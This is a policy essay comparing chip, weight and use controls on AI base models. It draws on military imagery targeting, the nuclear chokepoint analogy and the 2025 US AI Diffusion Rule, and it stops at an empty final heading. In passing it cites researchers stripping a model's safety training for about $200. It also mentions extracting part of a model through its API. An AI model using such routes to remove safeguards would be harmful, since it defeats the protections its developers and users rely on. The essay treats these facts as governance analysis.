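# Controlling AI Base Models or Policing Their Modification and Use

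## From base model to weapon: the points where a control can apply

A base model is a general-purpose AI model trained at large scale but not yet adapted to a particular task. Companies build most of these models for ordinary work such as writing, coding and reading images. Armed forces can adapt the same models for military work at a small fraction of the original training cost, and some already do.

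A government can control AI upstream or downstream. Upstream control restricts the base model, or the chips needed to make one, regardless of its intended use. Downstream control leaves the model unrestricted and regulates the people who modify or use it. Hosted access falls between the two. The developer keeps the model on servers it controls, and customers use it remotely.

The choice between controlling base models and policing their modification and use depends a good deal on who holds the item at each point from chip to battlefield, what an outsider can see, and whether anyone can still undo a step. Suppose that a US company has trained a general model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that accepts both text and pictures. An armed force in another country wants the model to sort aerial imagery for a targeting cell, the staff group that finds possible targets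 and passes them to units that can fire. The model would box each building or vehicle, label its type and condition, and put the images most worth an analyst's time first. In one version of the case, the company has published the model and the armed force downloads it; in the other, the company has kept the model to itself and the armed force buys access as a service.

### Chips and the training run

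Chip makers and data-centre operators hold the first item on the path. Governments can monitor this stage fairly well because advanced chips are physical goods that cross borders with paperwork. They usually control it by requiring an export licence, which is official permission to send a controlled item abroad. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), US law already required a licence before November 2026 for advanced chips bound for about 40 countries.

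A licence requirement can depend on the item or on the buyer, and a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released in mid-November 2026 includes both kinds. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), one part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil "regardless of their use", with an exception for US-headquartered recipients. Another part is an end-use control, which applies because of the buyer's purpose or identity, whatever the item's specifications. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China and Russia. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch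 estimate that the computing power threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

End-use controls are much older than this. *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) required exporters to get authorisation even for goods not on any control list if the authorities had told them that the goods "are or may be intended" for certain weapons.

Governments can block a shipment of chips, but they have had little control over the chips after delivery. The November rule is meant to change that. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that if a foreign data centre later turns its chips to the restricted use, the operator must get authorisation at that point. It is less clear whether BIS has the power to require this. WilmerHale points out that the agency used to advise that the export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because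 the seller ships nothing to the customer.

The next stage is the training run, in which thousands of chips work for months to produce the base model. Regulators usually express its scale in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. The developer controls everything at this stage, but a project of this size is hard to hide completely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists what an overseer might use to monitor it: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage. Much of this hardware does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. Still, mistakes are easiest to correct at this stage, because no copies of the model have left the developer, who can stop the run or finish it, test the model and decide not to release it.

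### Weights, and the fork after them

Training produces a file of weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with the file can run or alter the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

While the file stays on machines the developer controls, the model is closed-weight. A regulator can ask the developer about it or forbid the developer from sending it abroad, as the United States did on paper from January 2025 to November 2026. The developer can still withdraw the model. These options all depend on nobody stealing the file.

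That period ends when the developer releases the model as open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that such models "come with no undo button". Hugging Face, the main public repository, listed more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and its download counts don't show what people do with the models on their own machines. The developer can attach licence terms, but these are weak. *Beyond the Binary* cites Meta, whose licence prohibited military use and whose models the Chinese military allegedly used anyway. Whether or not the allegation is true, Meta had no technical means of stopping such use.

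The other branch is hosted access, in which the customer sends requests to the provider's servers and gets answers back, usually over an API, an interface through which one program calls another. The customer never receives the weights. Hosted access is partly upstream control, because the provider withholds the model, and partly downstream control, because the provider supervises what people do with it. The provider knows the account and payment details, can inspect the requests, and can close the account, although it cannot take back answers it has already delivered.

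*Beyond Training* (2026) compares how closely a provider can check customers during training and during use. A company that rents a training cluster is typically large and identifiable and has committed to a long job. Requests to a finished model are tiny and extremely numerous, and software generates many of them. Inspecting them one by one also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that inspecting a training run does not.

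### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data, and the resulting model is called a derivative model. Armies took an early interest in fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) explains that it appealed to the US Army because training a language model from scratch is prohibitively expensive and free models were already available to adapt.

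The closest published work to the invented case comes from disaster relief. Dietrich, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *GeBDA*, trained a small model from Gemma 4, Google's family of open-weight models, to compare satellite images from before and after a disaster. For each building, the model outputs four numbers that define a box around it and a fifth that grades the damage. Training ran for 25,000 steps on 64 Google chips, and the main dataset held about 11,000 image pairs. On an F1 scale, where 100 would mean no misses and no false alarms, the model scored 72.56 for finding buildings and 76.62 for grading the ones it had found. The grading score dropped to 48.99 when the later image came from radar instead of an optical camera. The model is a working prototype and still far from a finished tool.

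A model of 70 billion parameters would need more computing than that, but a method called LoRA can reduce the amount. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), which concerns an image generator adapted for military work, describes LoRA as leaving most of the original weights fixed. The adapted model replaces a block of weights, the matrix W, with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices, and training adjusts only B and A. If W measures 8,192 by 8,192, it holds about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W.

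A regulator sees very little of this work. Sixty-four chips is under a tenth of the number at which the new US data-centre rule takes effect, and Dietrich and colleagues used chips that are older and weaker than the H100. Baker and colleagues exclude activity on this scale from their verification scheme to avoid intruding on small users. Deleting the derivative model undoes the work only if every holder cooperates, and the base model remains available for another attempt. Control is easier in the hosted version, because some providers fine-tune models for their customers, which means they receive the training examples and keep the derivative model on their own servers.

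Data may be a tighter limit than chips. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested ready-made detectors for military use and concluded that fine-tuning on military images still helps, especially for small objects and air-to-ground views. It adds that suitable datasets remain hard to get.

### Into the field

A model that labels pictures becomes part of a weapon only when someone connects it to cameras, maps, databases and the people who give orders. The best-documented case is Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting platform, which Palantir integrates. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image models mark possible targets with a yellow box. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft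 or guns within reach by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. A language model in a separate layer answers analysts' questions and looks for patterns across thousands of detections.

At this stage, the armed force and its contractors hold the item. Their own government can see contracts, budgets and test results, but a foreign export authority can see almost nothing. Replacing one model with another can in principle reverse the integration, but it takes effort in practice. CSIS quotes a senior Pentagon official who said he could not easily switch to other models on classified networks.

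*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how a targeting cell finds potential targets, identifies and locates them, filters them down to the lawful ones, ranks them, assigns them to firing units and fires. In exercises, an army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than two thousand. Exercises tend to make new systems look better than they are, but CSIS reports that Maven has since helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) takes its user count from a Pentagon official. A commander can suspend the software at any time, but that doesn't undo strikes already carried out.

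### Which rule could stop each version

The two versions of the 70-billion-parameter case meet different obstacles.

| Rule | Downloaded weights | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for chips and data centres | No use after release; the fine-tuning is too small to trigger them | Could bind a foreign data centre that runs the model, if the customer and the volume fall within the rule |
| Export control on closed weights | No hold on a file that is already public | Keeps the file at home but leaves requests and answers alone |
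| Rule on fine-tuning | Depends on the armed force's own government, or on catching a contractor | The provider can refuse the job |
| The developer's terms of use | The developer may never learn of a breach | The provider can close the account |
| Weapons review | The armed force's own state can halt fielding | The same |

The last row refers to the legal review of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the laws of war, requires of its parties. It is the only check that works the same way whether the model was downloaded or hosted, and the state that wants the weapon controls the review entirely. A foreign government could act with confidence on a downloaded model only before it was published. With a hosted model, it has several later chances to intervene, most of which depend on a private company.

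### Why intent is hard to read

The law calls items with both civil and military uses "dual-use items". The EU definition, reproduced in Respectus' *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021), expressly includes software. With most dual-use goods, an official can at least ask what the buyer wants them for and check whether the answer fits, but this check is unusually difficult for image-sorting models.

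The data behind the disaster model come from *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), which published 850,736 building outlines from 19 natural disasters, with damage graded from 0 (none) to 3 (destroyed). Its stated purpose was humanitarian, and its coverage of disasters such as hurricanes, floods and wildfires supports that. Yet two of its authors belonged to the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which later produced image models for Maven, helped to get some of the imagery released. An inspector who went by names and affiliations would therefore have flagged a standard resource for disaster relief, even though these links don't make xBD a weapons project.

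The output is no better a guide to whether a model is being used for relief or for targeting. Relief workers want to know which buildings have collapsed, and so does an artillery staff after a strike; Probasco notes that Maven stores battle damage assessments. *DisasterInsight* (Tehrani, 2026) tests whether models can also recognise what each building is for. Rescue teams need that information to find hospitals, and targeting cells need it both to choose targets and to avoid hospitals. If a contractor opened a hosted account in the name of a relief project, the provider might see only ordinary pictures of damaged streets.

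This ambiguity has limits. A training set full of labelled tanks reveals its purpose, and a serious targeting project will probably need one because targeting requires military images. But only someone who can see the training set will notice, and when an armed force downloads the model and trains it privately, no one else can see it.

Regulators have responded by looking at who the customer is. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS declared that supplying computing power to train models for companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries is a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use. A customer's headquarters is easy to look up, unlike its purpose, but a rule based on headquarters catches a Chinese relief agency's contractor and misses a hostile project run from a country that isn't under embargo.

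### Where the disagreement lies

People who accept all of the above still disagree about what to do, mainly over open weights, enforcement and verification. On open weights, they disagree about whether upstream control justifies its drawbacks when capable models are already public and more keep coming. Enforcement depends on who would catch violators. A small team with a downloaded file is harder to find than a few large developers, and a hosted provider would be policing its own customers. Verification matters because rival states would each want proof that the other was keeping an agreement. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually check large training runs, given years of technical work. A fine-tuning job on 64 chips inside a military base is much harder to check.

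## The case for controlling base models: restrict the scarcest input

If an official cannot tell a relief project from a targeting project by looking at it, one way out is to stop trying and control something that both projects need. This is the appeal of a chokepoint, an input to a weapon that is necessary, scarce and in few hands, so that a government that controls the input also controls the weapon. The argument rests on five premises:

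1. The weapon does not work without the input.
2. The input is scarce.
3. Making more of it takes a lot of money and time.
4. Few organisations hold it or can make it.
5. Nothing else works nearly as well in its place.

When all five conditions hold, a government can guard a few sites and mostly leave everyone else alone. It doesn't need to know what anyone intends. If any one fails, the control may slow people down without stopping them. For example, if the input is cheap to make, a buyer who can't get a licence will soon make their own.

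### Fissile material

Most people who make this argument have nuclear weapons in mind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards the most frequently cited model for governing AI internationally.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, divides making a bomb into three stages: producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, building a device around it, and fitting the device to a missile or aircraft. Producing the material is the hardest stage and, apart from a test explosion, the most visible, so international controls have concentrated on it. Design is much harder to control. The study judged that the basic principles had been widely known for decades, and that a competent designer could be confident in a simple bomb without a nuclear test.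 The Carnegie Endowment (2001) reported general agreement that most states could design an early-generation bomb. A design team can also work unnoticed in an ordinary office, whereas enriching uranium requires a large and complex plant.

The IAEA therefore keeps accounts of the material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, member states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations against what is there. Their unit is the "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”* that this is roughly the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out a bomb. It is not a critical mass, and a bomb can be made with less. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. The figure sets the inspectors' workload,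 because they must visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits. Halving the plutonium figure would therefore roughly double the visits.

This accounting works partly because nuclear material can't be copied. If 8 kg of plutonium leaves a store, the store is 8 kg short. Uranium's enrichment can also be measured. The most common power reactors burn fuel that is 2% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer more than 80%, and the IAEA sets its threshold at 20%. An inspector with the right instrument can tell whether a sample is above or below that threshold, and most of the civil industry can operate below it.

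The Office of Technology Assessment also considered export limits on powerful computers, which are useful to bomb designers. It concluded that strict limits would matter much less than limits on equipment for making fissile material, because less powerful computers were good enough for a first bomb and more and more countries were making them.

Even fissile material was an imperfect chokepoint. Iraq pursued an older enrichment method whose equipment was easier to buy, and the 1993 study described secret domestic production as probably a greater danger than diversion from inspected plants. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) acknowledges such failures, including North Korea, but still gives nuclear controls some credit for the small number of nuclear states and the absence of nuclear terrorism. That seems fair, since a chokepoint can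 be worth guarding even if some determined states get past it.

### The cost gap between training and adapting

In AI, the closest thing to enrichment is the training run. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing it takes:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word, part of a word or a patch of an image. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter.

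The table applies the rule to the 70-billion-parameter model from the imagery example. Each GPU (the type of chip most used for AI) is assumed to do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and to cost $5.60 an hour, the rental price that Sastry and colleagues estimated for Nvidia's H100.

| | Training the base model | Fine-tuning it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 100 million |
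| FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^19 |
| GPU-hours | about 4.4 million | about 29 |
| Rental cost | about $25 million | about $160 |

The ratio between the columns is 150,000. The parameter count cancels out, so this is the ratio of the token counts, and a fine-tuning set ten times larger would cut it to 15,000. The assumed speed is about 40% of the H100's peak. Using the 30% that Sastry and colleagues assumed in their own estimate would raise both costs by about a third but not change the ratio.

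With 2,000 GPUs, training would take about three months. Fine-tuning would need several GPUs, because the model doesn't fit in one H100's memory, but a team could finish it in an afternoon. The table leaves out staff, failed experiments and data, and an armed force would probably pay far more than $160 for labelled military images. Still, the small figure is realistic. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

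This gap is the strongest argument for upstream control. The training run is slow, expensive and visible, which gives a government a chance to act that no later step offers. But the gap also means that once an armed force has the base model, computing costs will hardly hold it back.

The model in the table also falls below the compute thresholds that governments have set for the largest models, so those rules would have missed it. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its general reporting threshold at 10^26.

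### Chips as the chokepoint

Sastry and colleagues use their own judgement to rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model that results, on four properties that overlap with the five premises. Detectability is how easily an outsider can find the input or model, and excludability is how well its holder can keep others from using it. Quantifiability is how easily anyone can measure it, and concentration is how few suppliers it has.

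| | Chips | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentration | High | Low | Medium | High |

The evidence that large models need many chips is strong. The computing used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, mostly because developers kept paying for more chips.

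Supply is also very concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, so this premise holds better for chips than for nuclear goods. A rule on AI chips could also leave most computing unaffected, since Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were AI chips.

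Several proposals build on these facts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends that the United States and its allies keep strengthening chip export controls to preserve a "chokehold on compute" that a future international agency could use.

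The weakest premise in the case for restricting chips is that they have no substitute. Sastry and colleagues expect buyers who can't get the best chips to smuggle them, rent them through the cloud or use larger numbers of worse ones. Gomes cites a network, broken up by the US Department of Justice, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. He also notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek, working under export restrictions, released a model in January 2025 that it claimed could rival the leading ones at a fraction of the cost. Scher and Thiergart write that a state could spread a forbidden training run over several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, and that better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a run needs.

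Chip controls still have some use, because smuggling chips or finding workarounds takes money and time. But Sastry and colleagues suggest that such controls may affect when an actor gets a capability more than whether it ever does. The delay is useful if the government uses the time, for instance to build defences.

Chips also differ from uranium in that they don't become part of the weapon. Sastry and colleagues point out that they are closer to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. A state that loses its supply of new chips keeps the models it already has and can run them on far fewer chips than it took to train them. Chip controls therefore restrict future models, and restricting an existing model requires controlling its weights.

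### Weights as the chokepoint

In the nuclear comparison, a model's weights correspond to enriched uranium, the costly product that someone turns into a weapon. At first, the weights seem to fit the premises. A weapon built around a large general model needs them, they cost millions of dollars to make, and only a handful of companies have the weights of the most capable models.

But this cost applies only to the first copy. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, whereas a second kilogram of plutonium costs about as much as the first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the limits of the IAEA as a model for AI governance, since anyone who gets access to weights can distribute them without the physical constraints that apply to fissile material. Sastry and colleagues argue that a person who downloads a set of weights needs only moderate expertise to bypass the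 huge computing cost of training, whereas a person who learns how a bomb works still has to find the uranium.

Copying also defeats inventory checks, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. There is no obvious unit to count, either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* contrasts nuclear inspectors, who can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, with AI evaluators, who can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. AI also has no equivalent of the 20% enrichment line, because the same weights can serve a hospital or an artillery staff. Regulators use training FLOP as a substitute, but this measures the computation that went into a model and is a poor guide to what the model can do for a weapons programme.

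So weights are scarce only while their holders keep them secret. Controlling them is more like guarding the design of a bomb, which governments have largely given up on, than guarding plutonium. But unlike a bomb design, which is of little use without the nuclear material, the weights are most of what the user needs.

The argument is more convincing when it combines the two controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes restricting chips much as governments restrict fissile material, and also securing model weights and sensitive research. Chip controls make it harder for a rival to train its own model, and security makes it harder to steal one instead. Either control would be much weaker alone. Even together, they depend on no comparable model already being free to download.

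### Weapons that need no large model

Many military uses of AI don't depend on large-scale computing, the scarce input. Sastry and colleagues concede this, giving specialised military AI as an example of a small-scale use that controls on computing would probably miss. Their best illustration is a civilian model, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It outperformed people at this task after fewer than 10^23 operations of training, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took.

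Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) go further in *Mind the Gap* and argue that models built for one military purpose often do that job better than general ones. Gospel and Lavender, the Israeli systems that helped choose targets in Gaza, were not foundation models (the paper's term for general-purpose base models). The disaster-mapping prototype that Dietrich and colleagues trained on 64 chips also shows how little computing a useful image model can need.

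A government could respond by lowering the threshold for dangerous subjects. The 2023 executive order did this for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which developers had to report once training reached 10^23 operations. But on the assumptions in the cost table, 10^23 operations take about 69,000 GPU-hours and cost less than $400,000, which many universities and start-ups could afford. A threshold low enough to cover narrow image models would also cover a large number of ordinary developers. That would weaken the argument for upstream control, which depends on having few people to watch.

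Supporters of upstream control can reply that the strongest general capabilities still come from only a few developers. Better algorithms and chips make any given level of performance cheaper, but they also let the richest developers build more capable models. Sastry and colleagues expect this to continue as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. Gomes, who opposes restricting open weights, agrees that the computing for advanced training has kept concentrating, even though the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in about two years. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%.

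The strength of this reply depends on whether the user needs the best model or just one that is good enough. An armed force sorting aerial images needs a model that finds vehicles reliably, and last year's model will still do that after a better one comes out. In a cyberattack on a well-defended network, the defenders may have the latest model, so an older one could be nearly useless to the attacker. Upstream control is therefore much more effective against cyberattacks than against image sorting. Withholding the newest base models from a system like Maven would weaken its language layer but leave most of its image detection unaffected.

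Sastry and colleagues also favor acting upstream because rules on use would be too weak by themselves. Running one copy of a model takes so little computing power that regulators could never find every copy, especially those held by thieves or hostile states. Some harms also spread far beyond the place where the model runs, as when someone shares a design for a new pathogen online. It makes sense to address harms like these before the model exists. The case is weaker for an image sorter, which does its damage through a particular armed force's guns and aircraft.

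### The argument from personal data

Khlaaf and colleagues also want governments to act before models are modified or used, but they reject both computing thresholds and limits on releasing weights. They think people debating AI policy have focused on the hypothetical danger that AI will help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and have neglected the surveillance and targeting that armed forces already do with AI.

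One argument for controlling base models concerns their training data. Companies train commercial models on personal information scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. The same information is valuable to an intelligence service that wants to find and follow people. If an armed force builds a system on one of these models, the system may retain some of that value, and an adversary can extract pieces of the training data by studying the model's answers. Removing the data afterwards doesn't reliably work. Researchers have shown that when a developer makes a model "unlearn" a record, the change itself can let an attacker reconstruct it.

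On this view, control has to come before training. Khlaaf and colleagues want developers to keep personal data out of commercial models, and they want limits on the sale of such data to extend to models trained on it. A 2024 US order restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to certain countries but did not cover models trained on that data. Khlaaf and colleagues also suggest separating military AI from commercial models, partly because nobody can trace all the data and labour behind a commercial model or be sure that no one has tampered with it.

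Their criticism of computing thresholds is largely right for the weapons they have in mind. Almost no model had reached the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations when they wrote, so the order did not affect existing military uses. They are less convincing when they argue that protecting weights is futile because attackers can copy a model through its API. One of the studies they cite for this recovered only part of a commercial model, which is a poor reason to stop protecting the full set of weights.

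The link between personal data and targeting also needs more evidence. Gospel and Lavender relied on personal data, but they were not commercial general-purpose models. The paper's examples of commercial models in targeting were mostly proposals and sales pitches, such as a suggestion that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers recognise things on a battlefield. Military use of general models has since become much less hypothetical with Maven, but that doesn't show that personal data in a model's training helped anyone choose a target.

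Later proposals have mostly taken a different approach. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists chips and research ideas, but not training data, as the inputs to secure. Gomes shares the doubts about thresholds but proposes building safeguards into the chips that train and run models.

Personal data would make a poor chokepoint because it is plentiful and cheap, and many brokers sell it. A government could stop its own companies from training on its citizens' records, but a hostile intelligence service could buy similar records elsewhere and train its own model. The proposal makes more sense as a way to protect the people in the data than as a way to deny anyone a weapon, and how much it protects them depends on the weapon. It could matter a good deal for a system that picks out named individuals, but a model that sorts aerial pictures of buildings and vehicles would work about as well without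 personal data.

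## Export controls on model weights: the US rule of 2025 and China's draft of 2026

Model weights are hard to contain, but two governments have tried to control their export. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of the largest closed models to the US export control list in January 2025. BIS removed them in November 2026 without having enforced the control. In October 2026, China proposed export licences for the core technology behind its own leading models. Both texts use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but they would cover quite different models.

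### What the US entry covered

The US rule gave model weights a new classification number, 4E091, on the country's export control list. The classification applied to models that took 10^26 or more operations to train. Later training such as fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. At the rental price used earlier for the 70-billion-parameter model, that run would cost roughly $400 million. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took about one-sixteenth of 10^26 operations.

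The entry did not cover published weights, however large the model. US export rules treat technology as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) notes that whether an open-weight model qualified would depend on its licence terms.

A closed model also needed no licence if it took fewer operations to train than a model that matches the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. In effect, the threshold was 10^26 operations or the number needed to match that published model, whichever was higher, so it could rise as open models improved. A developer could classify its own model or ask BIS to do it, and the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy could give technical opinions.

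BIS described this as an exclusion for closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, which isn't quite the same as counting operations. BIS noted that closed developers had private methods that got more capability out of the same computing. If N came from the open developer's own, less efficient training run, a closed model could use fewer than N operations, beat the open model on every benchmark and still need no licence. Measuring N by the most efficient known method would mostly fix this, but BIS's summary doesn't specify how to measure N.

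The last exclusion covered closed models built on published ones. A company could train published weights further and keep the new weights unpublished without needing a licence, as long as the extra training stayed below a limit. BIS's preamble gives the limit as 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever is higher. Mondaq gives 10^25 operations or 10%. The preamble is more authoritative because BIS wrote it, but an exporter would have had to follow the wording of the list entry itself.

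### Models trained abroad

An export rule would achieve little if a company could train the same model in another country on US-controlled chips and sell the weights from there. To prevent this, BIS used a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain items made abroad with US technology. Such a rule already covered advanced chips. Under the 2025 rule, if a developer outside the United States used those chips to train a closed model above the threshold, US export rules also applied to the weights, wherever they went.

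For example, a Taiwanese factory might make chips with American software and sell them to a data centre in France. If a French company then trained a large enough closed model on them, it would have had to follow US rules when sending the weights to a customer in Brazil. BIS argued that a training run of this size required advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. A developer could not avoid the rules by fine-tuning the finished model on other chips or by quantising it (storing each weight less precisely to save space).

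Under the rule, US cloud companies were also supposed to treat it as a warning sign if a customer headquartered outside a list of favoured countries wanted to rent machines to train a model above the threshold. They were then supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights.

### Who could receive the weights

In principle, 4E091 required a licence for every destination, but how easily a company could get the weights depended mainly on where it had its headquarters. The favoured list had the United States and 18 partners: 12 countries in western and northern Europe, plus Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

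- A company with headquarters in a listed country could receive weights under an exception, without applying for a licence, if it stored them in a facility that met BIS's security conditions. The facility could be almost anywhere, but not in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.
- Other applications for listed countries had a presumption of approval.
- Companies with headquarters elsewhere faced a presumption of denial, even if their data centre was in London.

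A US developer could have put its weights in its own secure data centre in India to serve customers there, but BIS would normally have refused to let it give a copy to an Indian company. Indian customers could still have used the model through an API, because the rule put no new restrictions on that kind of access.

US law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. BIS waived the license requirement for such exports to permanent staff of companies from listed countries, so a Chinese engineer employed by a California developer could have kept working with the weights.

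### Three invented models

Suppose one company trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and another trains a model of the same size and publishes it. A third company downloads the published model, fine-tunes it and keeps the result closed.

| Model | Operations | Position under 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 3 × 10^26 | Controlled |
| Published model | 3 × 10^26 | Not controlled |
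| Closed fine-tune of the published model | 3 × 10^26 plus the fine-tuning | Not controlled if the fine-tuning takes no more than 7.5 × 10^25 |

The closed model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, three times the threshold. If the published model is the best one available, and it can't be matched with fewer operations, N is also 3 × 10^26. The closed model remains controlled because it took no fewer than N operations. But a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have stopped being controlled on the day the other company published its model.

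The limit for the fine-tune is 25% of 3 × 10^26, or 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which is higher than the fixed allowance of 2 × 10^25. This is about 1.8 million times the 4.2 × 10^19 operations used to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model for aerial images, and almost 12 times the amount needed to train that model in full. With Mondaq's figures, the limit would be 3 × 10^25. Ordinary military fine-tunes fall far below both limits, so the difference matters only for very large projects, such as a company that adds 5 × 10^25 operations of training.

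Under the US rule, a hospital in Warsaw that asked for a copy of the closed model would have faced a presumption of denial because Poland wasn't on the list, while an armed force anywhere could have downloaded the equally large published model and modified it for targeting. 4E091 would not have stopped a contractor from exporting a closed version adapted for targeting either, although separate US controls on military buyers might have.

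### The drafters' case

BIS relied on an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could support military and intelligence work, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS singled out weights because the other parts of a model are easier to get. Developers often publish their architectures and supporting code, or rivals can reverse-engineer them, but these are of no use without trained weights. Training new weights takes large numbers of advanced chips, which the same rule restricted, so a rival who could get neither weights nor chips would have no finished model and no way to make one. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommended the same pair of controls later in 2025.

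BIS chose a presumption of denial because model weights are easy to copy. One leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do, and BIS thought it would be hard to stop the weights from spreading further. BIS wanted the licence requirement to apply worldwide because Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and weights are much easier to move than chips.

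BIS set the threshold at 10^26 because smaller models were already on machines all over the world and available from foreign developers, so restricting them would have been pointless. Government experts expected the next generation of models, at 10^26 and above, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. Mondaq reports that BIS did not think any model met the control's criteria yet. The agency also accepted that the amount of computing is only a proxy for what a model can do, and promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

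BIS's reasons for not controlling open weights were explicitly provisional. In January 2025, it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models to be less powerful than the best closed ones. It concluded that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". For instance, small research groups used open weights to study safety, and small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on them.

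This was a reasonable position while open models lagged. It also meant that whenever a developer published a better open model, N could rise and free more closed models from control without any decision in Washington. That was sensible in a way, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download an equivalent. But it made the scope of a US security rule depend partly on what foreign companies, including Chinese ones, chose to publish.

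The rule was weaker against theft, because someone who steals weights doesn't apply for an export licence. Its security conditions covered weights that a company sent abroad under the exception, and BIS assumed that developers were already guarding their best models closely at home. If that assumption was wrong, the rule offered little help. It could have slowed legal transfers, which BIS also wanted, so that experts could study each generation of models and prepare safeguards before the weights spread.

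### How the US rule ended

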